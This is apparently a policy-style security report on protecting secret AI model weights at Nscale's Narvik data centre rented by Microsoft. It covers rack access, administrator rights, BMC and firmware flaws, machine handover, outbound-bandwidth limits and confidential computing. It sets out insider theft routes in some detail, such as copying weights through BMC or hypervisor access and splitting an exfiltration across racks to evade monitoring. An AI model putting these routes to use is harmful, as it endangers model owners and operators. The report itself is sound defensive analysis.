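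Fourth, someone who can reach the machines could add a device, such as one that records network traffic or gives an outsider a way in. Microsoft encrypts network traffic "with some exceptions", which it does not list. The very fast traffic between GPUs is a plausible exception.

Removing a drive triggers an alarm within seconds and leaves an empty slot, and a search at the door can stop the thief. An added device may go unnoticed for months, and only regular inspection of the racks is likely to find it.

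### Microsoft's rules and the official guidance

Microsoft's published rules for its data centres require people to get time-limited approval before they visit and to pass through full-body metal screening when they enter and leave the machine floor. They may bring in only approved devices. Cameras cover the front and back of every rack, and Microsoft keeps the recordings for at least 90 days unless local law requires otherwise. A Microsoft employee or someone approved by the site's management escorts visitors.

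Microsoft also separates physical access from access to data. According to Microsoft, the engineers who repair hardware have standing access to the site but not to customer data, while the service teams, some of whose members can reach customer data, have no physical access by default. A single dishonest employee should therefore not have both kinds of access.

It is unclear how much of this applies in another company's building, because Microsoft describes its layers of physical protection as those of data centres "physically managed by Microsoft". Azure has long run in data centres managed by other companies too. In an audit report for the year to March 2018, Microsoft (2020) described a network of "Microsoft and third-party managed datacenters". The clearest published rule for such third-party sites survives in a passage, apparently Microsoft's own, reproduced by SymphonyAI, a software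 company that uses Azure. Under that rule, the hosting provider's staff cannot log in to Azure or enter the room and cages that hold Azure's machines.

That rule suits colocation, where Microsoft owns the machines in the cage. At Narvik, Nscale owns the machines, and the rule would bar its technicians from the room that houses them. Either Microsoft will send its own technicians to do the repairs, which is conceivable for an order this large, or it has relaxed the rule for machines it rents. The second is more likely, since Nscale is hiring engineers for this kind of work at Narvik.

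Azure's audit reports would be one way to find out who can physically reach the machines. Auditors check Microsoft's control of physical access, cameras and critical maintenance, and customers can get the reports through Microsoft's Service Trust Portal. The reports Microsoft lists date from November 2024 and February 2025, before it signed the Narvik contract, so a model owner would need a later one that names the Narvik site.

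The British guidance divides duties much as the colocation rule does. NPSA, then called the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), published it with the National Cyber Security Centre in February 2022, in separate versions for data centre owners and users. It covers seven areas of risk, which The Stack lists as location and ownership, the perimeter and buildings, the data hall, meet-me rooms (where telecoms companies' cables join the site's network), people, suppliers and cyber security.

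CPNI tells data centre owners that, in most operating models, the operator is responsible for securing the perimeter, the site and the building. Data owners should add protection around their own networking equipment. An operator may refuse to let customers inspect its security arrangements for meet-me rooms, but it should give them details and assurances during tendering, under a confidentiality agreement. NPSA's *Data centre security for users further information* (2022) adds that a data centre owner should be able to demonstrate layered security. NPSA's *Data Centre Security*, a leaflet for owners' senior leaders, describes the risk strategies of operators and customers as interdependent.

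The trade publication Datacenter Dynamics predicted that experienced operators would find the guidance "high level and of little use". That is fair for Microsoft, whose own rules are far more detailed. The guidance is more useful to a model owner, who can use it to draw up a list of questions to ask. Its main weakness for a site like Narvik is that it tells customers to protect their own equipment, while Microsoft probably owns none of the machines there. It would have been a natural starting point for Loughton, but it has no official standing in Norway. At least one part of it, NPSA's page for users, was still the 2022 version in April 2026.

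The Norwegian Government makes security one of the two main themes of its data centre strategy, alongside value creation, and says the industry must be regulated. Rules about server cages and visitor escorts are more likely to come from the National Security Authority (NSM) or the communications regulator, Nkom, than from a national strategy. Neither is known to have published rules specifically for Microsoft's halls at Narvik.

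### Measures and what they cost

Repair time alone is a weak argument against strict security rules, because slower repairs would lose little rent. At roughly $2.70 per GPU-hour, an idle tray loses about $11 an hour, and an idle rack about $194. Narvik's first order would fill about 13,000 trays. If one in ten needs opening each year, and security adds an hour to each repair while the whole rack stands idle, the lost rent would be about $250,000 a year. The contract is worth roughly $1.2 billion a year. Delaying every repair by a full day would raise the loss to around $6 million, or half a per cent of the contract's annual value. The failure rate is an assumption, and these figures leave out wages, contractual penalties and Microsoft's lost sales.

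The first choice is a separate locked hall, or cages within a shared one. Either keeps out other tenants and their visitors and adds only minutes to a repair. Microsoft's first order at Narvik is large enough to fill all three of Hent's buildings, so it may get whole buildings there without asking. At Loughton, Microsoft was to be the anchor tenant, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. Anchor tenants usually share a site with other tenants, so Microsoft might have needed cages there. Nscale has to agree early to any internal partition, since pipes, cables and fire exits must fit around it.

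A locked hall does not keep out the operator's own staff, so Microsoft might also want to control the door system and cameras. Nscale could then admit only people Microsoft had approved. Approval would barely delay a technician on a standing list, but a specialist who arrives at night could wait hours. Nscale and Nordscale would both have to give up some control of their own building, and they would need an exception for fires. They would also have to agree on the cameras with their employees, and Norwegian rules on filming staff may well require them to delete recordings sooner than Microsoft's usual 90 days.

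Under a two-person rule, nobody opens a rack alone. Microsoft already requires two members of its data centre operations team to supervise storage media that leave the secure area. The rule is stronger if the two people have different employers, since they are less likely to be friends or to share a manager. Finding the second person delays the work, perhaps by minutes during the day and by an hour or more at night. Nscale has to agree to extra staff on every shift, and Microsoft will probably pay for them through a higher price.

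Seals and door sensors on the racks show afterwards whether someone has opened them. Checking and replacing a seal takes a few minutes. Microsoft or an independent firm should do the checking, because it achieves little if the technician who breaks the seal also records its number. Nscale must agree because it owns the racks, and the maker should confirm that the seals do not affect the warranty.

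Deliveries need similar care, because an altered part is easiest to bring in as an ordinary spare. In Microsoft's own data centres, staff compare each item with its work order and scan it into an inventory, and they inspect unscheduled deliveries before anything enters a computer room. Checking a part only when it is needed could delay the repair by hours. Keeping a locked store of checked spares avoids most of the wait, but Nscale and Dell have to agree on the records, and someone has to pay for the idle stock.

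Destroying failed drives on site barely delays the repair, because the replacement goes in at once. The obstacle is that manufacturers often want a faulty part back before they replace it under warranty, so Nscale needs terms that let it keep failed drives. Lenders with a claim on the equipment may also have to consent to destroying the drives. Microsoft requires on-site destruction for some of its own equipment, depending on how it classifies the equipment.

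The model owner can take part in any of these negotiations only if Microsoft includes it. OpenAI has the clearest reason to ask to be included. Its spokesperson said in April 2026 that it would work with Microsoft "to access compute in Norway", according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, so it is the outside developer most likely to have weights at Narvik.

### A failed tray at Narvik

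The sequence below is a reconstruction of what would happen if a GPU failed in a tray serving a secret model. The first step follows the routine in Nscale's job advertisement for a *Network Operations Center Associate* in Glomfjord, and the rest follows ordinary data centre practice. The reconstruction assumes that Nscale's technicians do the repair, that Microsoft has nobody on site and that no two-person rule applies.

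| Step | What happens | Are the operator's staff alone with equipment that has held weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alarm | Nscale's control room logs the fault, tries the standard remedies, opens a ticket and alerts an engineer | No, if they work remotely |
| 2. Shutdown | Microsoft moves the work to other machines and, if the tray still responds, wipes its drives; the tray then loses power | No |
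| 3. Opening the rack | A technician enters the hall and unlocks the cabinet | Yes, with the failed tray and up to 17 others that may still be running |
| 4. Removal | The technician disconnects the cables and coolant lines and slides the tray out | Yes, with its drives within reach |
| 5. Workbench | The technician takes the tray to a repair room and looks for the fault | Yes, perhaps for hours and out of view of the hall's cameras |
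| 6. Replacement | The technician fetches a spare from the store and installs it | Yes, with the rest of the rack; the spare itself has never held weights |
| 7. Return to service | Microsoft checks the new tray and loads the weights | No, once the technician has locked the rack and left |
| 8. Waiting for collection | The failed tray sits in a store until Dell or a courier takes it away | Yes, possibly for days |

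The workbench and the store are the weakest points, because nobody is in a hurry there and removing a drive from a dead tray sets off no alarm. Wiping the drives in step 2 would help, but a tray with a serious electrical fault may not respond to the command. A leak is worse, because the technician may have to shut down the whole rack and bring in a cooling contractor, who then stands beside all 18 trays.

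The best remedy is to remove the drives at the rack, on camera and with a second person present, and lock them in a box until a machine on site destroys them. This adds perhaps ten minutes to the repair and means that a technician at the workbench can't copy the model from the tray.

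## Who holds administrator rights over the machines

Locked racks do not stop someone who logs in from another country. Every layer of a GPU cluster has administrators, whose accounts let them change how that layer works. At Narvik they may work for Nscale, Microsoft, Nordscale or an equipment maker. Some could only switch machines off, while others could copy a whole model remotely.

### What Nscale keeps for itself in a standard service

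The best public evidence of how Nscale divides these rights comes from G-Cloud 15, a catalogue from which British public bodies buy cloud services, where the IT company Computacenter resells Nscale's cloud. This service is separate from Microsoft's contract, and Microsoft has far more bargaining power than a council or university renting a few GPUs.

According to Computacenter's *AI Platform As A Service on Nscale Sovereign AI Cloud*, customers can create servers, start and stop work on them, and set up storage. They cannot change the firmware, the high-speed InfiniBand network, the storage system's internals, or OpenStack, the software that manages the cloud's servers and networks. Only Nscale operates these. The restrictions seem to apply to bare metal too, since customers order it through the same tools. So a customer who rents bare metal from Nscale's catalogue avoids the hypervisor but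 does not control the whole machine.

Customers can check on Nscale through a real-time record of its activity, which it keeps for at least 12 months. Changes to the hardware or fabric beyond the standard service need a separate arrangement with Nscale, and Microsoft is the kind of customer that would ask for one. The listing is therefore a guide to what Microsoft would get at Narvik if it had negotiated nothing better.

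### From the power supply up to Azure

An administrator might read weights, copy them, alter them or interrupt their use. Copying is less serious than reading if the weights are encrypted, because the copy is useless without the key. Altering weights can break a model or, with more skill, change its answers.

Whoever administers the power and cooling controls, probably Nordscale, could stop a hall or damage chips by cutting off the coolant, but could not get the weights through those controls. They could still help an accomplice who has tampered with a server by forcing it to restart, since many changes take effect only then.

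The BMC, each server's built-in management computer, is the lowest layer from which someone could steal weights. NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, warns that attackers can use a BMC to manipulate data on attached drives and to disable Secure Boot, a check that a server starts only approved software. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers found 18 flaws in a widely used BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits. Once they controlled the BMC, they used its remote keyboard and screen to change the server's startup settings and got a command line on the server without any user's password. Secure Boot was already off on that machine, but they confirmed that they could have disabled it through the BMC.

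A BMC administrator already has the password, so they need none of those flaws. Restarting a server empties its GPU memory, so the administrator would have to copy the weights from an unencrypted drive, or plant software and wait for Microsoft to load the model again. They could also alter weights on an unencrypted drive.

Malicious firmware could let someone read, copy or alter the weights. Nvidia distributes the firmware for a GB300 machine in signed packages, with separate version numbers for the GPU, the baseboard management controller (BMC), the startup program and several smaller parts. The signatures should stop administrators from installing their own firmware, but may not stop them from installing an older, genuine version with a known flaw.

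The boundaries between these layers can also fail. The boards that carry the GPUs have their own management controller, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), an entry in a database of security flaws, describes a flaw that could let a BMC administrator take over that controller. The flaw affected a development version of the GB300 firmware. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) rates the flaw medium, at 6.7 out of 10, and Nvidia issued a fix in September 2025, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025).

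Some network cards also have their own processors. Nvidia compares its BlueField card to "a server embedded within the server itself". In a GB300 rack design published by Cisco, each compute tray has one BlueField card for its traffic with external systems. The card's administrator could block or copy that traffic, including any unencrypted weights arriving from storage.

According to Nvidia, BlueField cards also have a "zero trust" mode that lets the card's administrator stop the server's administrator from replacing the card's firmware. Cloud companies use such restrictions to protect their networks from tenants. Nscale might want to control the cards to protect itself from Microsoft, and Microsoft might want to control them to protect itself from Azure's customers. They cannot both have final control of the same card, and it is unknown which of them has it at Narvik.

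NVLink, the connection between the GPUs in a rack, has administrators too. In the GB200 version of the NVL72 rack, it runs through nine switch trays, each with its own operating system and BMC, according to Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. An administrator could interrupt a model by disconnecting some of its GPUs from the rest. To steal the weights through NVLink, they would probably need their own GPU in the same group and a way to make Microsoft's software share memory with it. That is unlikely if Microsoft rents whole racks.

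While a model is running, the fabric carries mostly intermediate results, not weights. The best time to copy weights is when a server loads them across the fabric from storage or another server. Some fabrics also let one machine read another's memory directly, so an administrator who added their own machine to Microsoft's part of the network might be able to read data from the servers' memory as well as intercept traffic. Encrypting the traffic would prevent most of this, but it is hard to do at such speeds without slowing the work.

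Storage administrators can copy, alter or delete any files they can reach, and read them if they have the keys. Backups create further copies, which a model owner who asks only about the GPU servers could easily overlook. Computacenter lets customers back up "model binaries and weights" and choose what to include and how often. Nscale's *Infrastructure Services* promises to encrypt stored data with separate keys for each tenant, but this stops Nscale's own staff from reading the data only if they cannot use the keys.

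A hypervisor's administrator can normally read, copy or alter the weights in a running virtual machine without restarting anything. In the Computacenter service, Nscale supplies the hypervisor. Bare metal removes that route. According to Nvidia's *Workload Isolation*, bare metal significantly reduces the access the infrastructure operator may have but costs the most, partly because the operator has to clean each machine between tenants. The operator may still have access to the baseboard management controller (BMC).

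The cluster scheduler decides which program runs on which machine. Its administrator could start a program with permission to open the model's files, then use it to read, copy or alter them. This would be harder to notice than an unexpected server restart because it would look much like ordinary work. If Microsoft rents bare-metal servers, it probably runs the scheduler itself.

Azure's control software is at the top, and Microsoft uses it to install its systems, place models on machines and grant access to storage. An administrator with broad enough rights there could read, copy, alter or interrupt models at many sites, not just Narvik. Nscale cannot prevent this, so a model owner needs assurances from Microsoft about Microsoft's administrators, whichever building the model runs in.

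### A flaw in the BMC

A flaw in a BMC can let in attackers who have no password. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports one such flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC, BMC software that more than a dozen manufacturers use. MegaRAC could skip the password for requests from inside the server, but it recognised them by an address that the sender could forge. By forging it, Eclypsium's firmware security researchers created an administrator account on an HPE server running the latest firmware.

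Eclypsium scored the flaw 10 out of 10 for BMCs connected to the internet, and found roughly 1,000 such BMCs. If the attacker first has to get onto a neighbouring network, the score is still 9.6, or 9.4 on a newer scale. Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published its findings, but on 25 June 2025 the US cyber security agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are using. CISA set a deadline of 16 July for action, according to the official US record, NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*.

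The fix is in MegaRAC versions 12.7 and 13.5. AMI sent it to the server makers, which each had to build it into their own update, and the servers' owners then had to take machines out of service to install it. Neither company has published which BMC software the Narvik machines use. Dell uses its own BMC software on most of its servers, so this flaw may never have affected them.

How the fix reached servers matters more for Narvik than this one flaw. If Nscale maintains the firmware, the safety of Microsoft's weights depends on how soon Nscale installs each fix, which it can do only after Microsoft has moved its work off the server. The contract therefore needs one deadline for Microsoft to move its work and another for Nscale to install the fix. Under Nvidia's definitions for AI clouds, the service agreement determines which scoring system is used to classify a flaw as critical, so the companies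 also need to agree on one.

### Three ways to divide the rights

Nscale could keep all the lower layers, as it does in the Computacenter service. The engineer on shift could then restart a frozen server, read its fault logs and update its firmware without calling anyone. Nscale could also reasonably promise a level of uptime, because it would control most of what might break. Computacenter targets at least 99.9 per cent availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, and customers get credits if the service falls short.

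Computacenter's support terms are inconsistent, so customers should read them closely. Computacenter gives the response time for the most serious faults as one hour in one place and 15 minutes in another. It says the one-hour response is available around the clock under the standard agreement, but elsewhere limits standard support to weekday office hours. Only the enhanced level clearly includes night cover, and its price and division of duties are negotiable.

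Under this arrangement, anyone who breaks into Nscale's management systems could reach the weights of all its tenants. Nvidia's tools for cloud operators do not solve this, because they mainly protect the operator and the next tenant from the current one, whereas Microsoft also needs protection from the operator. Nvidia's *Overview* of its bare-metal controller lists the principle that "The machine is untrustworthy", and Nvidia includes a lock that keeps tenants out of the BMC.

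Microsoft could instead take over everything above power and cooling. It already has engineers on duty at all hours, and far fewer outsiders would have accounts on the machines. If a machine failed at night, Microsoft would diagnose the fault remotely and tell Nscale's technician which part to swap. Nscale could then promise only power, cooling and a time limit for each swap, so Microsoft would be responsible for the rest of the uptime it promises its customers. Nscale might well object, because it owns the machines and has borrowed against hardware like them, and a failed firmware update by Microsoft could leave it with racks that do not start. Dell may also want logs from the BMC before it honours a warranty.

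The companies could also share control of the lower layers. Microsoft would hold the passwords, Nscale's engineers would request access to a particular server for a particular repair, and both companies could see a log of that access. Nscale could still make repairs at night, but someone at Microsoft would have to be awake to approve them. A half-hour wait for approval would use up most of a 43-minute monthly downtime allowance if the service were down, though one failed tray rarely stops a whole service. The contract should specify whether time spent waiting for approval counts as downtime. Approvals can also become a formality when there are dozens a week, and the log is of little use if the people it covers can edit it.

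For secret weights, Microsoft should hold administrator rights over the lower layers of the system (the BMCs, network cards and fabric) and give Nscale access only by approval. Complete control by Microsoft would be slightly safer in theory, but Narvik is 200 kilometres inside the Arctic Circle and needs some local access for emergencies, so in practice the two arrangements would be much the same. The terms the companies have agreed are unknown. Nscale's advertisement for shift engineers at Narvik includes upgrades and critical incidents, which would be hard to handle without some access to the lower layers. This suggests that Nscale either controls those layers or shares control of them.

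### Handing the machines over

If Microsoft takes the lower layers, Nscale has to hand them over without keeping a way to regain access. The companies have not published a procedure for this, so the order below is based on the NSA's recommendations and the steps that Nvidia's software automates for cloud operators.

1. Nscale and Microsoft make an inventory of every part that has its own login. If each of a rack's 18 compute trays has a BMC and a network card with another, and each of its nine switch trays has one too, that makes 45 controllers per rack, or about 32,500 for the first order. Nobody could do this by hand, but Nvidia's software can find new hardware automatically. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* suggests recording the server model and firmware versions, and who supplied the evidence for each.

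2. Microsoft verifies the firmware, and preferably reinstalls it from signed packages that it has obtained itself. Eclypsium warns that new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware. This has to come before the passwords change, because an altered BMC could record the new ones. It could also report a false version number, so Microsoft needs evidence from a separate chip, such as a hardware root of trust.

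3. Microsoft sets new BMC credentials, different for every controller, and stores them where Nscale's staff cannot see them. CISA (2023) says that organisations often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and the separation of networks.

4. Microsoft isolates the management network. In Nvidia's designs, BMCs have an "out-of-band" network of their own, apart from the ones that carry the tenant's data. Only a few guarded machines of Microsoft's should be able to reach it, and it should have no route to the internet. Eclypsium found that an attacker might send harmful commands from one BMC to every other on the same segment, so Microsoft should also divide the network into small parts.

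5. Nscale's accounts are the next to go, including those that its monitoring programs and Dell's support staff use. Microsoft should first check that its own access works, then remove the old accounts and test that they fail. Nscale still needs temperatures and leak alarms to run the cooling, which Microsoft can supply as a feed that does not allow changes.

6. Microsoft sets up monitored emergency access for Nscale. The password stays sealed until an emergency, and opening it alerts both companies. The engineer logs in through a single guarded server that records the session, and the access expires after a few hours. Afterwards Microsoft changes the password and checks the firmware again before any weights return to the machine.

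Emergency access has to work when Microsoft's connection to Narvik has failed, since that is when Nscale is most likely to need it. The recording equipment and at least one copy of the password must therefore be on site. Two people from different employers should have to open the seal together, because otherwise an insider might create the emergency by cutting the connection.

A replacement tray needs the same treatment as a new one. If one tray in ten needs replacing each year, Microsoft would have to put about 25 trays a week through these steps at Narvik. Shortcuts are most tempting with replacements, and one such as setting a standard password on every spare would undo much of the original handover.

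### The outgoing link

An administrator who can read the weights still has to get them out. A trillion-weight model can fit in one terabyte, which is eight trillion bits. The table shows how long it takes to send that much data at full speed.

| Speed per second | Where a thief might find it | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits | A link with a deliberate limit | About 22 hours |
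| 1 gigabit | A management port | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits | A fast data centre connection | About 13 minutes |
| 400 gigabits | A top-speed network card | 20 seconds |

At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could finish copying the weights before anyone read the alert, but at 100 megabits a second the transfer would take long enough for both the night shift and the day shift to have a chance to notice it. A thief could shorten these times by compressing the weights, though this would somewhat reduce the quality of the stolen model.

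A limit on outbound data is practical because a model's answers are small compared with its weights. If a rack produces 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, at about four bytes each, it sends out 16 megabits of text a second. Packaging the text for delivery could multiply that several times and still leave it under 100 megabits a second. The limit would not slow the loading of a new model, because those weights travel inward.

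The limit has to apply to each rack or server. On the same assumption, the first order's 722 racks would together send out about 11.6 gigabits of text a second. A limit for the whole site would have to be at least that high, which would let a terabyte out in under 12 minutes. Theft at 100 megabits a second would add less than one per cent to the normal flow, so someone watching only the total would probably miss it. A thief with access to ten racks could also take a tenth of the weights from each at that speed and finish in just over two hours. Besides setting a speed limit, Microsoft would therefore need to watch for unusual destinations and for small flows that go on for many hours.

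Some legitimate traffic would exceed the limit. Images and video are much larger than text, and customers may download models they have adapted at Narvik. If the machines also train models, they will regularly save unfinished weights, perhaps to another site. Microsoft could allow these transfers to approved addresses only, but an administrator might misuse any of these exceptions.

It is unclear who controls and monitors the outgoing link at Narvik, or who would have done so at Loughton. Microsoft probably runs the connection between its machines and the rest of Azure, because it is unlikely to send customers' traffic through a supplier's network without its own controls. Nscale or a telecoms company may own the cables and some of the equipment. The safest arrangement would be for Microsoft to limit outgoing traffic at its servers' network cards while Nscale separately counts the traffic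 leaving the building. A dishonest Microsoft administrator could not then hide a large transfer by editing Microsoft's logs, and Nscale could count the encrypted data without being able to read it.

Microsoft also has to prevent anyone from copying the weights out through the management network. Nvidia's *Performance Requirements* specifies one-gigabit-per-second ports for that network, which is slow for a data centre but fast enough to send out a terabyte in an afternoon. If Nscale connects the network to the internet so that its engineers can work from home, a thief could use that connection to avoid every limit on Microsoft's link.

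## Keeping the weights unreadable to the site operator

Encrypted weights are useless to a thief without the key. Companies have long encrypted data stored on drives (at rest) and sent over networks (in transit). Confidential computing is newer and protects data in the memory of a running machine (in use). A model at Narvik would be in use almost all the time, so whether Nscale's staff could read it depends largely on confidential computing.

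### From Microsoft's storage to the GPUs

Suppose Microsoft serves a secret model from Narvik. The weights start as files in Microsoft's own storage, probably in another country. Microsoft sends them over a network to the site, where the servers save them on drives. To start the model, a server's processor reads the files into main memory and passes the weights to the GPUs, which keep them in their own memory and exchange data over fast links as they work.

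| Where the weights are | Protection on an ordinary server | Who could read them there | What confidential computing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage | Encrypted | Microsoft's administrators who can use the key | Nothing |
| Network to Narvik | Encrypted, perhaps with exceptions inside the site | Whoever controls an unencrypted stretch | Nothing, but the model owner can encrypt the files separately |
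| Drives at Narvik | Probably encrypted | Administrators of the running server | The key arrives only after a check of the server |
| Main memory | None | Administrators of the host software, and possibly of the firmware | Encryption or isolation, if the processor supports it |
| Link from processor to GPU | None | The same administrators, or someone with equipment on the link | Encryption |
| GPU memory | None | The same administrators | Isolation from the rest of the server |
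| Links between GPUs | None | In principle, whoever controls the links | Encryption on newer hardware |

Disk encryption protects a drive that is switched off or removed. While the server is running, it needs the drive's key, and its operating system gives decrypted files to any program with the right permissions. The weights also stay in GPU memory for as long as Microsoft serves the model, perhaps for weeks. An administrator of the running server can copy them from there without defeating the disk encryption.

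An encrypted drive offers less protection if the server unlocks it automatically at startup, because planted software can then read its contents. The remedy is to keep the key outside the server and send it only after checking what software has started.

Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that protecting main memory alone would not be enough, because the weights also pass through GPU memory. Nvidia's first GPU with confidential computing, the H100, therefore encrypts data on its way to and from the processor. The encrypted data is held in a shared area, which Nvidia calls a bounce buffer, until the receiving chip collects and decrypts it. The H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted, but blocks access from the rest of the server and relies on the memory chips being inside the same package as the GPU, where they are hard to tap. The GPUs in a GB300 rack probably work the same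 way.

### How many copies one rack can hold

At eight bits per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Each GPU in a GB300 rack has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, according to HRP's *GTC 2025 Summary* (2025), a reseller's copy of Nvidia's product notes. The rack's 72 GPUs together have up to 20,736 gigabytes, enough for 20 copies of the model, though the real number would be lower because the GPUs also need memory for customers' requests. At four bits per weight, which these GPUs handle especially fast, the limit would be 41 copies.

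The four GPUs in a single compute tray have 1,152 gigabytes of memory in total, so one tray can hold a complete copy of the model with about 150 gigabytes to spare. Microsoft might instead spread one copy over the whole rack to serve more customers at once. Each tray's GPUs would then hold about 56 gigabytes of weights, and a thief who read their memory would get less than 6 per cent of the model, which is useless without the rest. The tray's drives may still hold the whole file, however.

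If each rack in Narvik's first order held ten copies of the weights, GPU memory alone would contain more than 7,000 copies, and there would be others on drives, in main memory and in backups. With encryption, only the key and the machines that may receive it need protecting. This is much easier than guarding thousands of readable copies, but one badly protected machine can still leak the weights. The blogger elsiejang1 argues on these grounds in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a developer's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre that run them.

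### Attestation and key release

Attestation lets the tenant check a server before giving it the key. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the process for Blackwell, the GB300's GPU generation, in servers with AMD or Intel processors. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds a key broker, a service that holds the model's key and releases it only to machines that pass the check. For Microsoft and Nscale, the steps would be:

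1. Nvidia burns a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. Software and firmware cannot read it, and neither can the server around the GPU.

2. The server starts without the model's key, so it has only encrypted files. The chips record measurements, which are digital fingerprints of the firmware and software that have started.

3. Microsoft's checking service sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs a report containing that number and the measurements. Without the number, someone could alter the server and then present an old report from before the change.

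4. A verifier checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and compares the measurements with a list of known good values. Nvidia runs such a verifier online, and Nvidia publishes the certificates through another public service.

5. Microsoft applies its own rules. It might refuse firmware that is genuine but has a known flaw, or a machine that is not on its list for Narvik.

6. The key broker, outside the site, sends the model's key. It encrypts the key so that only the server that has just passed the check can open it.

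7. The server decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and loads them onto the GPUs.

Attestation would stop some of the attacks available to a BMC administrator. The administrator could still restart a server with altered software, but its measurements would no longer match the expected values and the broker would withhold the key. Nscale's administrators must not be able to control the broker, because anyone who controls it can skip the checks.

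According to Nvidia, the check normally happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to customers' requests. But if someone tampers with a server later, it already has the key. Microsoft can reduce this risk by repeating the check every few hours and shutting down any server that fails.

### What the tenant still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in Nscale with trust in other companies, above all Nvidia. Nvidia designs both the processors and the GPUs used at Narvik, writes much of their firmware, issues the certificates and publishes the known good values. A serious mistake in any of these, or the theft of Nvidia's signing keys, could let an altered server pass attestation. Microsoft could run its own verifier to avoid depending on the availability of Nvidia's online service, but it would still rely on Nvidia's certificates.

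A model owner also has to decide how far it trusts Microsoft. Azure's key service can withhold a key until a machine passes attestation, but if Microsoft sets the rules for releasing the key, the weights are hidden from Nscale but not from Microsoft. OpenAI or another developer could run the key broker itself and decide which machines receive the key. It would then share responsibility for keeping the service running, because Microsoft could not restart a server while the broker was down.

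The software that serves the model can also leak weights. Nvidia says its design for containers (packaged programs) does not protect against application vulnerabilities or attacks on availability, or secure networks and storage outside the protected environment. Attestation shows that a server is running an approved program, but that program may have a bug, so Microsoft would still need to limit outgoing data.

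The loss of speed is fairly small. Nvidia claims up to 98 per cent of normal performance for its protected servers, based on its own tests, so some workloads will lose more than 2 per cent. The loss comes partly from the extra work of sending many small tasks to the GPU and partly from slower transfers between processor and GPU. Serving suits this design well because the weights are transferred to the GPU once and then stay in its memory. If confidential computing reduced performance by 2 per cent at Narvik, Microsoft would lose about $25 million worth of computing a year on the first order. That is a hundred times the estimated cost of an extra hour on every repair, but still small compared with the cost of losing a leading model.

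### GB300 racks

Each GB300 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Grace processors, which are the weak point. According to a reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, Grace does not support Arm's system for confidential computing. That system hides a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor, roughly as AMD and Intel processors do. Nvidia had fixed Grace's design before Arm finished the specification, and did not want to delay the product.

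In another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether all chips that combine Grace and Blackwell lacked confidential computing, or only the small GB10, and was told that only the GB10 did. The two replies are compatible if the larger systems can protect the GPU but can't protect the processor in the usual way. Nvidia's July 2026 account of Blackwell's protection also suggests this. It covers servers with up to eight GPUs, including encryption of the links between them, and mentions AMD and Intel processors but not Grace.

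On 21 October 2026, Nvidia extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and introduced a version called Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Confidential Bare Metal is meant for developers of leading models who want to use dedicated servers owned by a cloud company or neocloud, which is very close to the situation at Narvik. The developer manages its own software, and hardware isolation, attestation and access controls protect the model. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the infrastructure provider as outside the "trusted boundary".

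Confidential Bare Metal probably works around Grace's missing feature by giving the whole machine to one tenant. AMD's and Intel's protection is designed for a virtual machine that shares a server with somebody else's hypervisor. On a dedicated server, Microsoft can check that all the software from startup onwards is its own, so there is no hostile hypervisor to guard against. That should protect the weights from a remote Nscale administrator, provided the check also covers the firmware.

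The scheme offers less assurance against someone with physical access to the rack. Sina reports that it protects data in memory but does not specify whether the Grace processor encrypts its main memory or only controls access to it. If the memory is not encrypted, anyone able to tap it while a model is loading could read the weights directly. A GB300 rack can now protect GPU memory, and Nvidia claims protection for the whole system, but full encryption of processor memory remains unconfirmed.

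If Microsoft uses the new scheme for the first 52,000 GPUs at Narvik, Nscale's remote administrators probably cannot read the weights. Otherwise, the weights are safe from them only to the extent that Microsoft has taken over the lower layers. Nvidia extended the protection to a type of rack it was already selling, which suggests that new firmware and software may be enough to add it, though neither Microsoft nor Nscale has announced such an update for Narvik. In either case, the GB300 halls need the stricter physical rules because their racks offer less certain protection against a technician with equipment.

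Leading models already run on this generation. Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure* that Anthropic had made its Claude models generally available on GB300 machines in Azure. It is not known which data centres those machines are in, and Microsoft may keep the most valuable weights in its own buildings.

### Vera Rubin racks

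The Rubin GPUs due at Narvik in 2027 come with a processor, Vera, that has confidential computing built in, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Each Vera has 1.5 terabytes of main memory. A rack has 36 Veras, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA GTC 2026*. Their combined main memory could hold more than fifty copies of the trillion-weight model, over twice as many as the GPUs in a GB300 rack could hold, so it is well worth protecting.

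StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the protection covers the processors, the GPUs and all the links between GPUs, and that every connection is encrypted. Nvidia describes this as one security domain for the whole rack. A large model can run across all 72 GPUs without its data leaving the protected area, compared with a limit of eight GPUs for the Blackwell servers in Nvidia's July account.

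| | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processor memory | Covered by Confidential Bare Metal; encryption unconfirmed | Protected by the processor itself |
| GPU memory | Isolated from the rest of the server | Isolated or encrypted |
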